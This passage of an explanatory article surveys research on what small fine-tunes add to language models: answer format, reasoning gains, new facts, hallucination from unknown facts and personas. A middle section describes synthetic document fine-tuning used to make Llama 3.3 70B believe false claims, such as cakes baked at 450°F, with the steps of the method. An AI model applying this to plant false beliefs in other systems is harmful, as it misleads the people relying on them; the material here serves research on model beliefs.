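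However, these scores are very low for OLMo 2 7B. In the checkpoint experiment, it solved 65.5% of GSM8K problems at the end of midtraining, before any fine-tuning. The two studies tested the model differently, and many of the wrong answers in the layer-wise study may have been failures of format. The inner layers may therefore be the best place to teach a model how to present its answers to this benchmark, but not necessarily where it learns to reason. When Zhao and colleagues swapped whole blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the examples they give.

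## Do a thousand examples teach new skills?

If fine-tuning only showed a model which format to use, its test scores should rise over the first few examples and then level off. Raghavendra and colleagues checked this by tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset held. They used tasks with right and wrong answers: mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which take more than one step of recall. For example, to name the government post held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, a model must first identify her as Shirley Temple.

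### How scores grow with more examples

Scores kept rising as the team added examples, and roughly followed a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so 1,000 examples should give

P = 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) ≈ 19.47 × 2.46 ≈ 48%.

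The measured score was 46.5%. Doubling the data multiplies P by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095, so a second thousand examples should raise the score from 48% to about 52.5%. Each further doubling brings a similar gain but requires twice as many new examples as the last one. Doubling the score would take about 200 times as many examples.

The table shows what doubling the data buys Llama 3 8B on each task, calculated from the fitted constants.

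| Task | Training data | b | Relative gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 7.66 | 9.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 7.77 | 9.3% |
| Instruction following | Conifer (requests with many constraints) | 11.90 | 6.0% |
| Instruction following | Dolly (general requests) | 21.12 | 3.3% |
| Programming | StarCoder Self-Align | 23.43 | 3.0% |

Ten times as much data raises the programming score by only about a tenth, which is close to the saturation that the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But the mathematics score is still clearly rising at 1,000 examples.

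The formula works only over a limited range. It predicts zero for an untuned model, whatever that model can already do, and it passes 100% at about 280,000 mathematics examples. It also fits some tasks loosely. After 1,000 examples, it predicts a score of 28% on the 100 multi-hop test questions, but the model scored 36%. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the rise in mathematics scores, which followed a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K.

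To see what was improving, the team had GPT-4o label each wrong answer for errors of format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This supports the hypothesis on format but contradicts the claim that a small dataset saturates performance. It doesn't settle whether the models gained a new ability, since Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models "can significantly improve their reasoning, or learn to apply it effectively".

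### Accuracy and preference

The same researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA team's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA's data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
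| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge preferred a model that got about six problems in seven wrong, by 84.4% to 0.24%. That model wrote like a chatbot, while the other had learned to write terse sub-questions followed by four hash signs and a number. The scoring may have favoured the format of the task data and so somewhat overstated the accuracy gap, but the judge's preference clearly doesn't measure skill at arithmetic. On multi-hop questions, the judge's preference agreed with accuracy, so a developer can neither assume that win rates are always wrong nor correct them by a fixed amount.

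### Hard mathematics from a thousand solutions

Two results from early 2025 seem to support the opposite conclusion. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions from Google's Gemini. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tuned the same model on 817 problems, with solutions from people and from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Both papers tested their tuned models on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 competition problems).

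| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| LIMO | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| LIMO | 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 100,000 (NuminaMath) | 6.5% | 59.2% |

The untuned model's AIME score differs by ten points between the studies, partly because the s1 team took one answer per problem and the LIMO team averaged over 16 answers. Scores from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

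Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions. They removed faulty items and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favoring long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. According to their own grader, only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set were correct. The model can't have gained much from the answers, so it probably learned to work at length and check its steps.

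Both teams credit pretraining for the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues compare their explanation to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues note that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice as many tokens as Llama 2's entire pretraining. When they tuned Qwen1.5 32B Chat, an older model of the same size, on their 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. A thousand examples can therefore help one model much more than another, although the two Qwen models also differ in their post-training.

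The s1 team's results with a larger dataset support a plateau in performance. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than training on the 1,000 selected examples, and 92.8% on MATH500. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME but 90.6% on MATH500, so careful selection mattered more here than for most general assistants. The AIME comparisons are rough because the test has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the difference between the full dataset and the selected 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 points.

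The s1 model also uses a method called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. The software can also cut the thinking short. Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the reported relation between thinking time and score to cutting the thinking short. By contrast, models trained by reinforcement learning learn to think for longer and exceed their earlier best scores.

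Neither study shows that a thousand examples turn a base model into a strong reasoner. Both start from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which had already been post-trained as an assistant. Reasoning models also wrote many of the example solutions, so the small datasets pass on some of what those models had learned in much longer training.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single problem. The model attempts the problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training on the best single problem raised Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

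One of the problems, which isn't hard, asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got the steps before the final cube root right, but its final answers varied. Of 128 attempts, 57.8% gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, and 6.3% gave the official answer of 12.8, which is slightly off. The table shows several ways of using this problem.

| What the researchers did | MATH500 |
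|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| Put the solved problem in the prompt, with no training | 59.0% |
| Trained for more varied output, with no reward for answers | 63.4% |
| Rewarded any answer in the required format | 65.4% |
| Rewarded correct answers | 72.8% |
| Rewarded correct answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

Most of the gain came from getting the model to finish with an answer in the right form. The untrained model sometimes rambled and never reached an answer. It scored almost the same (35.8%) under another grader that ignored the answer's format, so the gain wasn't just an artifact of the scoring program. Rewarding correctness added a further 7.4 points, which format doesn't explain.

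"One example" also understates the amount of training. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, so the model made about 1.6 million attempts over 1,540 steps. It learned from its own varied solutions, and the problem mainly provided a way to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

Results depended heavily on the starting model. Training on the sail problem raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems raised it even less, to 43.2%. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lacks the Math version's specialised pretraining, rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem and to 57.2% with 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better.

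### What the models had already seen

Several of these results rely on Qwen models and MATH500, and the models had probably seen many of the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5 Math 7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text exactly.

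This helps explain other groups' odd finding that rewarding Qwen models at random can improve their mathematics. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Random rewards did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. Rewarding correct answers, however, raised its performance above the team's estimate of the base model's limit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3 8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

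Contamination is less likely to account for all of the LIMO result. Ye and colleagues also tested the model on problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, chosen to reduce the risk of leaks, and the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. The training data contained no problems in Chinese. Better reasoning is much harder to separate from better recall in the one-problem experiments, which rely more on MATH500.

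### New skills or better odds?

Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can answer Lambert's objection about long chains of reasoning by arguing that base models could already produce them, though only rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

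Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. In another run, training raised the first-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The model had become more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others.

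Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 of these in GSM8K, and 24 of the 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

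More recent evidence supports this for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts. Longer training added what the paper calls a modest genuine gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect on format.

Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which is supervised tuning on a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. This seems to conflict with the claim that s1 and LIMO only activated an existing ability, since they used distillation too, but their datasets were hundreds of times smaller, so the result may not carry over. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the untuned model couldn't match s1 even when they took the most common of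 up to 64 answers. But a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only once, so it doesn't show what the untuned model could solve.

### Can reinforcement learning go further?

A model can gain new abilities without its overall pass@256 score rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable for the first time, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the overall score didn't rise.

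Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method adds so little on the hardest problems. It gives each attempt an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the attempts at that problem, and σ is their standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

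Their remedy is to show the model a few solutions before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, tuned it on a teacher's solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The roughly 60 examples helped extend what a model could solve, but only in combination with much more training on other problems.

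Tests of whether models can combine skills in new ways have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models could then handle longer lists and arrangements of operations not seen in training, though some arrangements stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but little ability to combine them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots brought no improvement on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

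Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the improvement a base model could borrow. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3 4B from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They changed only how the base model generated its answers:

| Change to the base model's output | AIME score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word | 13.2% |
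| Also use the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's first choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |

The models' token choices differed at only about 4% of positions. A single opening word accounted for about a third of the gain, which looks like a superficial effect. Most of the gain came from later choices, and simple rules for inserting words like "Wait" couldn't reproduce it. The base model with borrowed tokens also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so evidently reliability can improve with less loss of variety than usual.

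The dispute is partly about what it means to have a skill. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has the skill in one sense, but a user who can't tell which attempt is right doesn't benefit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the question by measuring the length of the program the model needs to reach a given score.

### Why developers use far more data

Small gains in the reliability of an existing skill can matter a great deal, and they matter more for agents that use tools over many steps than for single answers. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. On several tasks, the scaling curves were still rising at a thousand examples.

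A general assistant also needs many skills, and training on one doesn't teach the others. LIMA's examples did little for arithmetic or safety. The Tülu 3 recipe, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 939,000 supervised examples covering many such skills. Olmo 3's supervised data is about 20 billion tokens by Lambert's count, partly because reasoning solutions are long.

More data from strong teachers also seems to raise the highest score a model can reach. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a 32B model tuned on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's own version, tuned on 800,000, scored 72.6%. The s1 model scored 56.7% with budget forcing. The teachers differed, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's score.

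Reinforcement learning works better when earlier training has prepared the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems to control exactly what a model was trained on. With the same total compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data.

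Large developers also have little reason to limit their supervised data. Tuning on all 59,000 of the s1 team's examples took 394 GPU-hours, compared with seven for the chosen 1,000. Both figures are small next to the roughly 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero and to create supervised data, not counting pretraining. For a company already using that much compute, even a small improvement would justify tuning on the extra examples.

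## Can a small fine-tune add facts?

Facts are easier to test than skills, since a model shouldn't know about an event that happened after its pretraining data ends. But "learning a fact" can mean three things. Suppose a model trains on the question "Which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" and the answer, Miley Cyrus. Afterwards it might be able to:

- repeat the answer when someone asks the same question
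- give the answer when someone asks in other words, such as who sang Spotify's biggest hit of 2023
- use the fact in a further inference, such as naming the father of the artist with that song (Billy Ray Cyrus).

### A hundred news events

The example comes from Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event. They compared the base model with a copy tuned on 2,700 older questions, whose answers recall an event and then reason from it step by step. They added the new events either by training the model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response, or by stating the relevant event in the prompt at test time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

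| Model | Question | No new facts | Facts trained in | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base | Two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-tuned | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Reasoning-tuned | Two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The models were tested on the same direct questions they were trained on, so their scores after training show only that they can repeat an answer. The team didn't test reworded versions. In another run, the reasoning-tuned model trained for three passes on plain statements of the events, without the questions. It then answered 34% of the direct questions, hardly more than the 32% it answered with no new facts. Much of the 81% therefore seems to depend on having seen the questions in training.

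The two-step questions are better evidence of learning because neither model trained on them. The reasoning-tuned model's score rose from 27% to 55%, so about a hundred examples added facts it could use. This refutes the strict version of the claim about knowledge, but not the original one.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. The evidence is weak for facts trained into the weights. Training on them raised the two-step score by 28 points for the reasoning-tuned model and 25 for the base model, so most of the final gap existed beforehand. Many of the remaining errors came from models misremembering the event, even after training on it. The evidence is stronger for facts in the prompt, which raised the score by 44 points for the reasoning-tuned model and 22 for the base model.

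### Known and unknown facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions built from Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question in ten prompts with different example questions. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

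| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? |

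The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples, varying the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. With further training the model memorised them, and its test accuracy fell. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

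accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. The effect also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at questions about who founded a company.

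The damage is clearest when all the training examples come from one category. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training examples | All test questions, best | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
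| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising 6,142 unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had always answered them correctly.

### Training a model on what it knows

Gekhman and colleagues attribute the damage to training on answers that the model's existing knowledge doesn't support, which teaches it to give specific answers whether or not it has a basis for them. Training on answers it can already support teaches it to use the knowledge it already has. Developers can therefore limit the damage by stopping training early or filtering out unknown facts. The developers of Llama 3 took the second approach, aligning their instruction data with what the model had learned in pretraining.

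Training on maybe-known facts, rather than the easiest ones, gave the highest overall accuracy because it made the model more reliable on other facts that it only sometimes recalled. Gekhman and colleagues therefore think fine-tuning teaches more than style, even if most knowledge comes from pretraining.

A third option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". With a half-unknown training set, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy was the same after 50 passes. It answered fewer questions correctly overall (about 36% of all questions, down from 43%), but its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

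Filtering is harder for long answers, which can mix known and unknown claims. The method in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) edits each answer one claim at a time. It asks the base model five questions about a claim, samples two answers to each, and has another model remove the claim if the base model doesn't recall it. In one case, it deleted a correct figure for dark matter's share of all matter because the base model, Qwen3 4B, always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. In another, the base model attributed lyrics from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2 in all ten answers, so the method replaced the whole response with a refusal.

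### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but their results suggest a different cause. They trained models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed level.

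To find the cause, the team invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two further groups were in between. If the model were just learning to answer without grounds, all four groups should reduce its accuracy on real places equally. The table shows how much that accuracy fell after training on 10,000 invented facts, and how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities.

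| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for places with name-like names and at most 4 for places with random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. In their simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two names' representations are. The experiment covered only one kind of fact, so a habit of answering without grounds may still contribute with other kinds. Training the model to answer "I don't know" should help under either explanation, because it then has no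 new fact to store.

If interference is the cause, a developer can reduce it without giving up the new facts. The team penalized the model when its next-token probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. The penalty cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

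Ordinary instruction data did less damage. After Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With the penalty, its accuracy finished 3.1 points above the starting level, and the model also did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

### Borrowed phrases

The ChatGPT imitators described earlier also did poorly on factual questions after tuning on broad chat data. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024). They tuned Llama 2 and other base models on general instruction datasets, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade the answers.

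Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. A LoRA model tuned on general data also answered medical questions better than one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. More data didn't noticeably improve the LoRA models, which mainly learned how to begin a sentence and took the rest from the base model.

Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the fully tuned models' answers, and about 72% of these phrases also appeared in the tuning data. One model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, borrowed from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts traced 87% of the fully tuned models' hallucinated phrases to training examples about a related concept, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. These are human judgments about what caused an error, but the low LoRA figure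 suggests that chance overlap isn't the main explanation. The borrowing also resembles the interference between similar names.

The long, expert answers in LIMA's data also taught Llama 2 to write at length even when it knew little, and it padded its replies with made-up claims. When GPT-4 shortened the training answers, the tuned model's replies had less depth but were more factual and more helpful.

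Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning on general-purpose datasets doesn't add knowledge or skills, but they accept that tuning for a particular domain may work differently. The steady gains from task-specific mathematics data show that this distinction matters for skills, and later work shows that it also matters for facts.

### Implanting a fact with varied documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made Llama 3.3 70B Instruct treat false statements as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

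1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement is true.
2. Have a language model plan many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then write and revise them.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on them as in pretraining, using LoRA.

The tuned model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It also kept asserting most of the statements tested when another model argued against them over four turns. Statements that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable.

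LoRA therefore can add facts, given suitable data. Even the smallest possible LoRA update, of rank 1, worked after ten passes through the documents.

The false beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, so one false fact took more text than LIMA's whole dataset. Three hundred question-answer pairs of LIMA's average length, all about a single fact, would total about 225,000 tokens.

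The variety of the training documents mattered as well as their number. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on 40,000 documents that put the fact in varied settings, but they did much worse when they had to use the fact in a task or an estimate. A typical set of a few hundred question-answer pairs states each fact only once, so it provides neither paraphrases nor varied settings.

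The question-answer format doesn't itself prevent a model from learning facts. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. They worked less well when only the assistant's words counted toward the loss, as is usual in instruction tuning.

Facts that don't contradict what a model knows may need less text, though estimates vary widely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier pretraining experiments in which five rewordings were enough, but uses 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity in each language. In *SPA* (2026), training on five generated texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages gave only 58.2% accuracy on questions about the passages. Accuracy was higher with 27 texts per passage, and the study used up to 3,200. For another collection, it generated 455 million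 tokens, about 350 times the length of the source.

The extra text can help models learn facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models write their own study material from Wikipedia pages and then trained the models on it. Their 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 66% of a set of difficult factual questions, roughly four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning on the same pages.

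Implanting facts this way has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The copies kept their scores on general benchmarks but became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

A different model largely avoided this. It was trained on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt stating its fact. When a prompt stated a false fact absent from the training data, the model answered simple questions as if the fact were prior knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original Qwen3 8B. It was less convincing when users pushed back, and for events after its knowledge cutoff it often cited the prompt as its source.

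## Can a small fine-tune give a model a new persona?

A persona is the character, identity and manner that a model shows consistently in its replies. The simplest part to teach is a name. Ordinary pretraining data describes many assistants but doesn't specify which one the model is. Open recipes therefore often include a few question-answer pairs, such as "Who made you?" answered with the developer's name, and repeat them so that they still have an effect among hundreds of thousands of other examples. Without these pairs, a model may identify itself as ChatGPT or another assistant whose replies appear in its training data.

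Large recent models still misidentify themselves. According to the forum post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?*, users have reported that two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude. The post suggests training on Claude's outputs and contaminated training data as causes. However, a model can call itself Claude without having Claude's character, and teaching a whole character takes more data than teaching a name.

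### Building a character from a biography

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, turned LLaMA 7B into nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, with a separate model for each. They made the training data in three steps:

1. Take the character's Wikipedia article as a profile and split it into passages.
2. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo list several scenes that probably took place in the period a passage covers.
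3. Have it expand each scene into a script, with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts.

This produced about 1,600 scenes, or roughly 750,000 words, per character. That is somewhat more text than LIMA's whole dataset. Training took about an hour on eight GPUs.

The team then interviewed the models, using questions written with ChatGPT's help. GPT-3.5 graded the answers on a seven-point scale for five qualities: personality, values, memory of the character's life, avoidance of knowledge the character couldn't have, and stability over a long interview. The team compared the tuned models with Alpaca and Vicuna, two general assistants of the same size that had a description of the character in their prompts. The tuned models beat both on every quality except values, and overall they did about as well as ChatGPT.

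A fine-tuned model can sound convincing in character and still invent memories. When an interviewer asked the Beethoven model about its parents, it answered that its mother had worked as a seamstress in Vienna and helped it in its early years there. Shao and colleagues cite this answer as closer to a real person's than the other models' answers. It does sound that way, but Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

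In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) measured style and knowledge separately. They chose 100 characters from film and television scripts. GPT-4 answered general instructions in the characters' voices, producing 147,609 examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote another 20,484 question-answer pairs about the characters and their stories. The team trained a single LLaMA 7B model on the English-speaking roles, using a short description and some catchphrases in the prompt to set the role. They kept ten characters out of training to test the model on new roles. The table gives scores for overlap with reference answers (higher is better).

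| Model | Style, trained roles | Style, new roles | Knowledge, trained roles | Knowledge, new roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 12.9 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 24.2 | 23.2 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, role-tuned | 32.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4 with a role prompt | 57.6 | 60.2 | 32.3 | 29.9 |

The tuned model could imitate the style of characters it had never trained on, but it scored no higher than untuned LLaMA on knowledge about them. Even for the trained roles, its knowledge score fell from 38.1 to 21.4 when the team left out the question-answer pairs about the characters. GPT-4 leads in style partly because it also wrote the reference answers.

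### Where the character breaks

A LLaMA model fine-tuned to play Beethoven still has everything LLaMA learned about computers. A version trained only on scenes from Beethoven's life answered when asked to write a sorting program in Python. Shao and colleagues therefore added "protective" scenes, in which someone presses the character about things it couldn't know and the character is baffled. With fewer than 100 of these added, the model replied that it didn't understand the request. It still has the programming knowledge, and the team describes it as pretending to be unaware.

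Long conversations are harder to test. *RoleLLM* covers only single questions, and Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RMTBench* that most role-play benchmarks have the same weakness. Their benchmark has 80 characters and more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue, and it scores how well a model serves the user's purpose rather than how well it recites the character's background.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 300 question-answer pairs for each of 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from past eras. The tuned models stayed in character in 98.4% of answers about their name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person. They also had a detailed system prompt, which scored 100% without any tuning, so the prompt alone was enough to establish the identity. Tuning helped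 more on open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where a judge's rating of how in-character the answers were rose from 59 to 87 out of 100.

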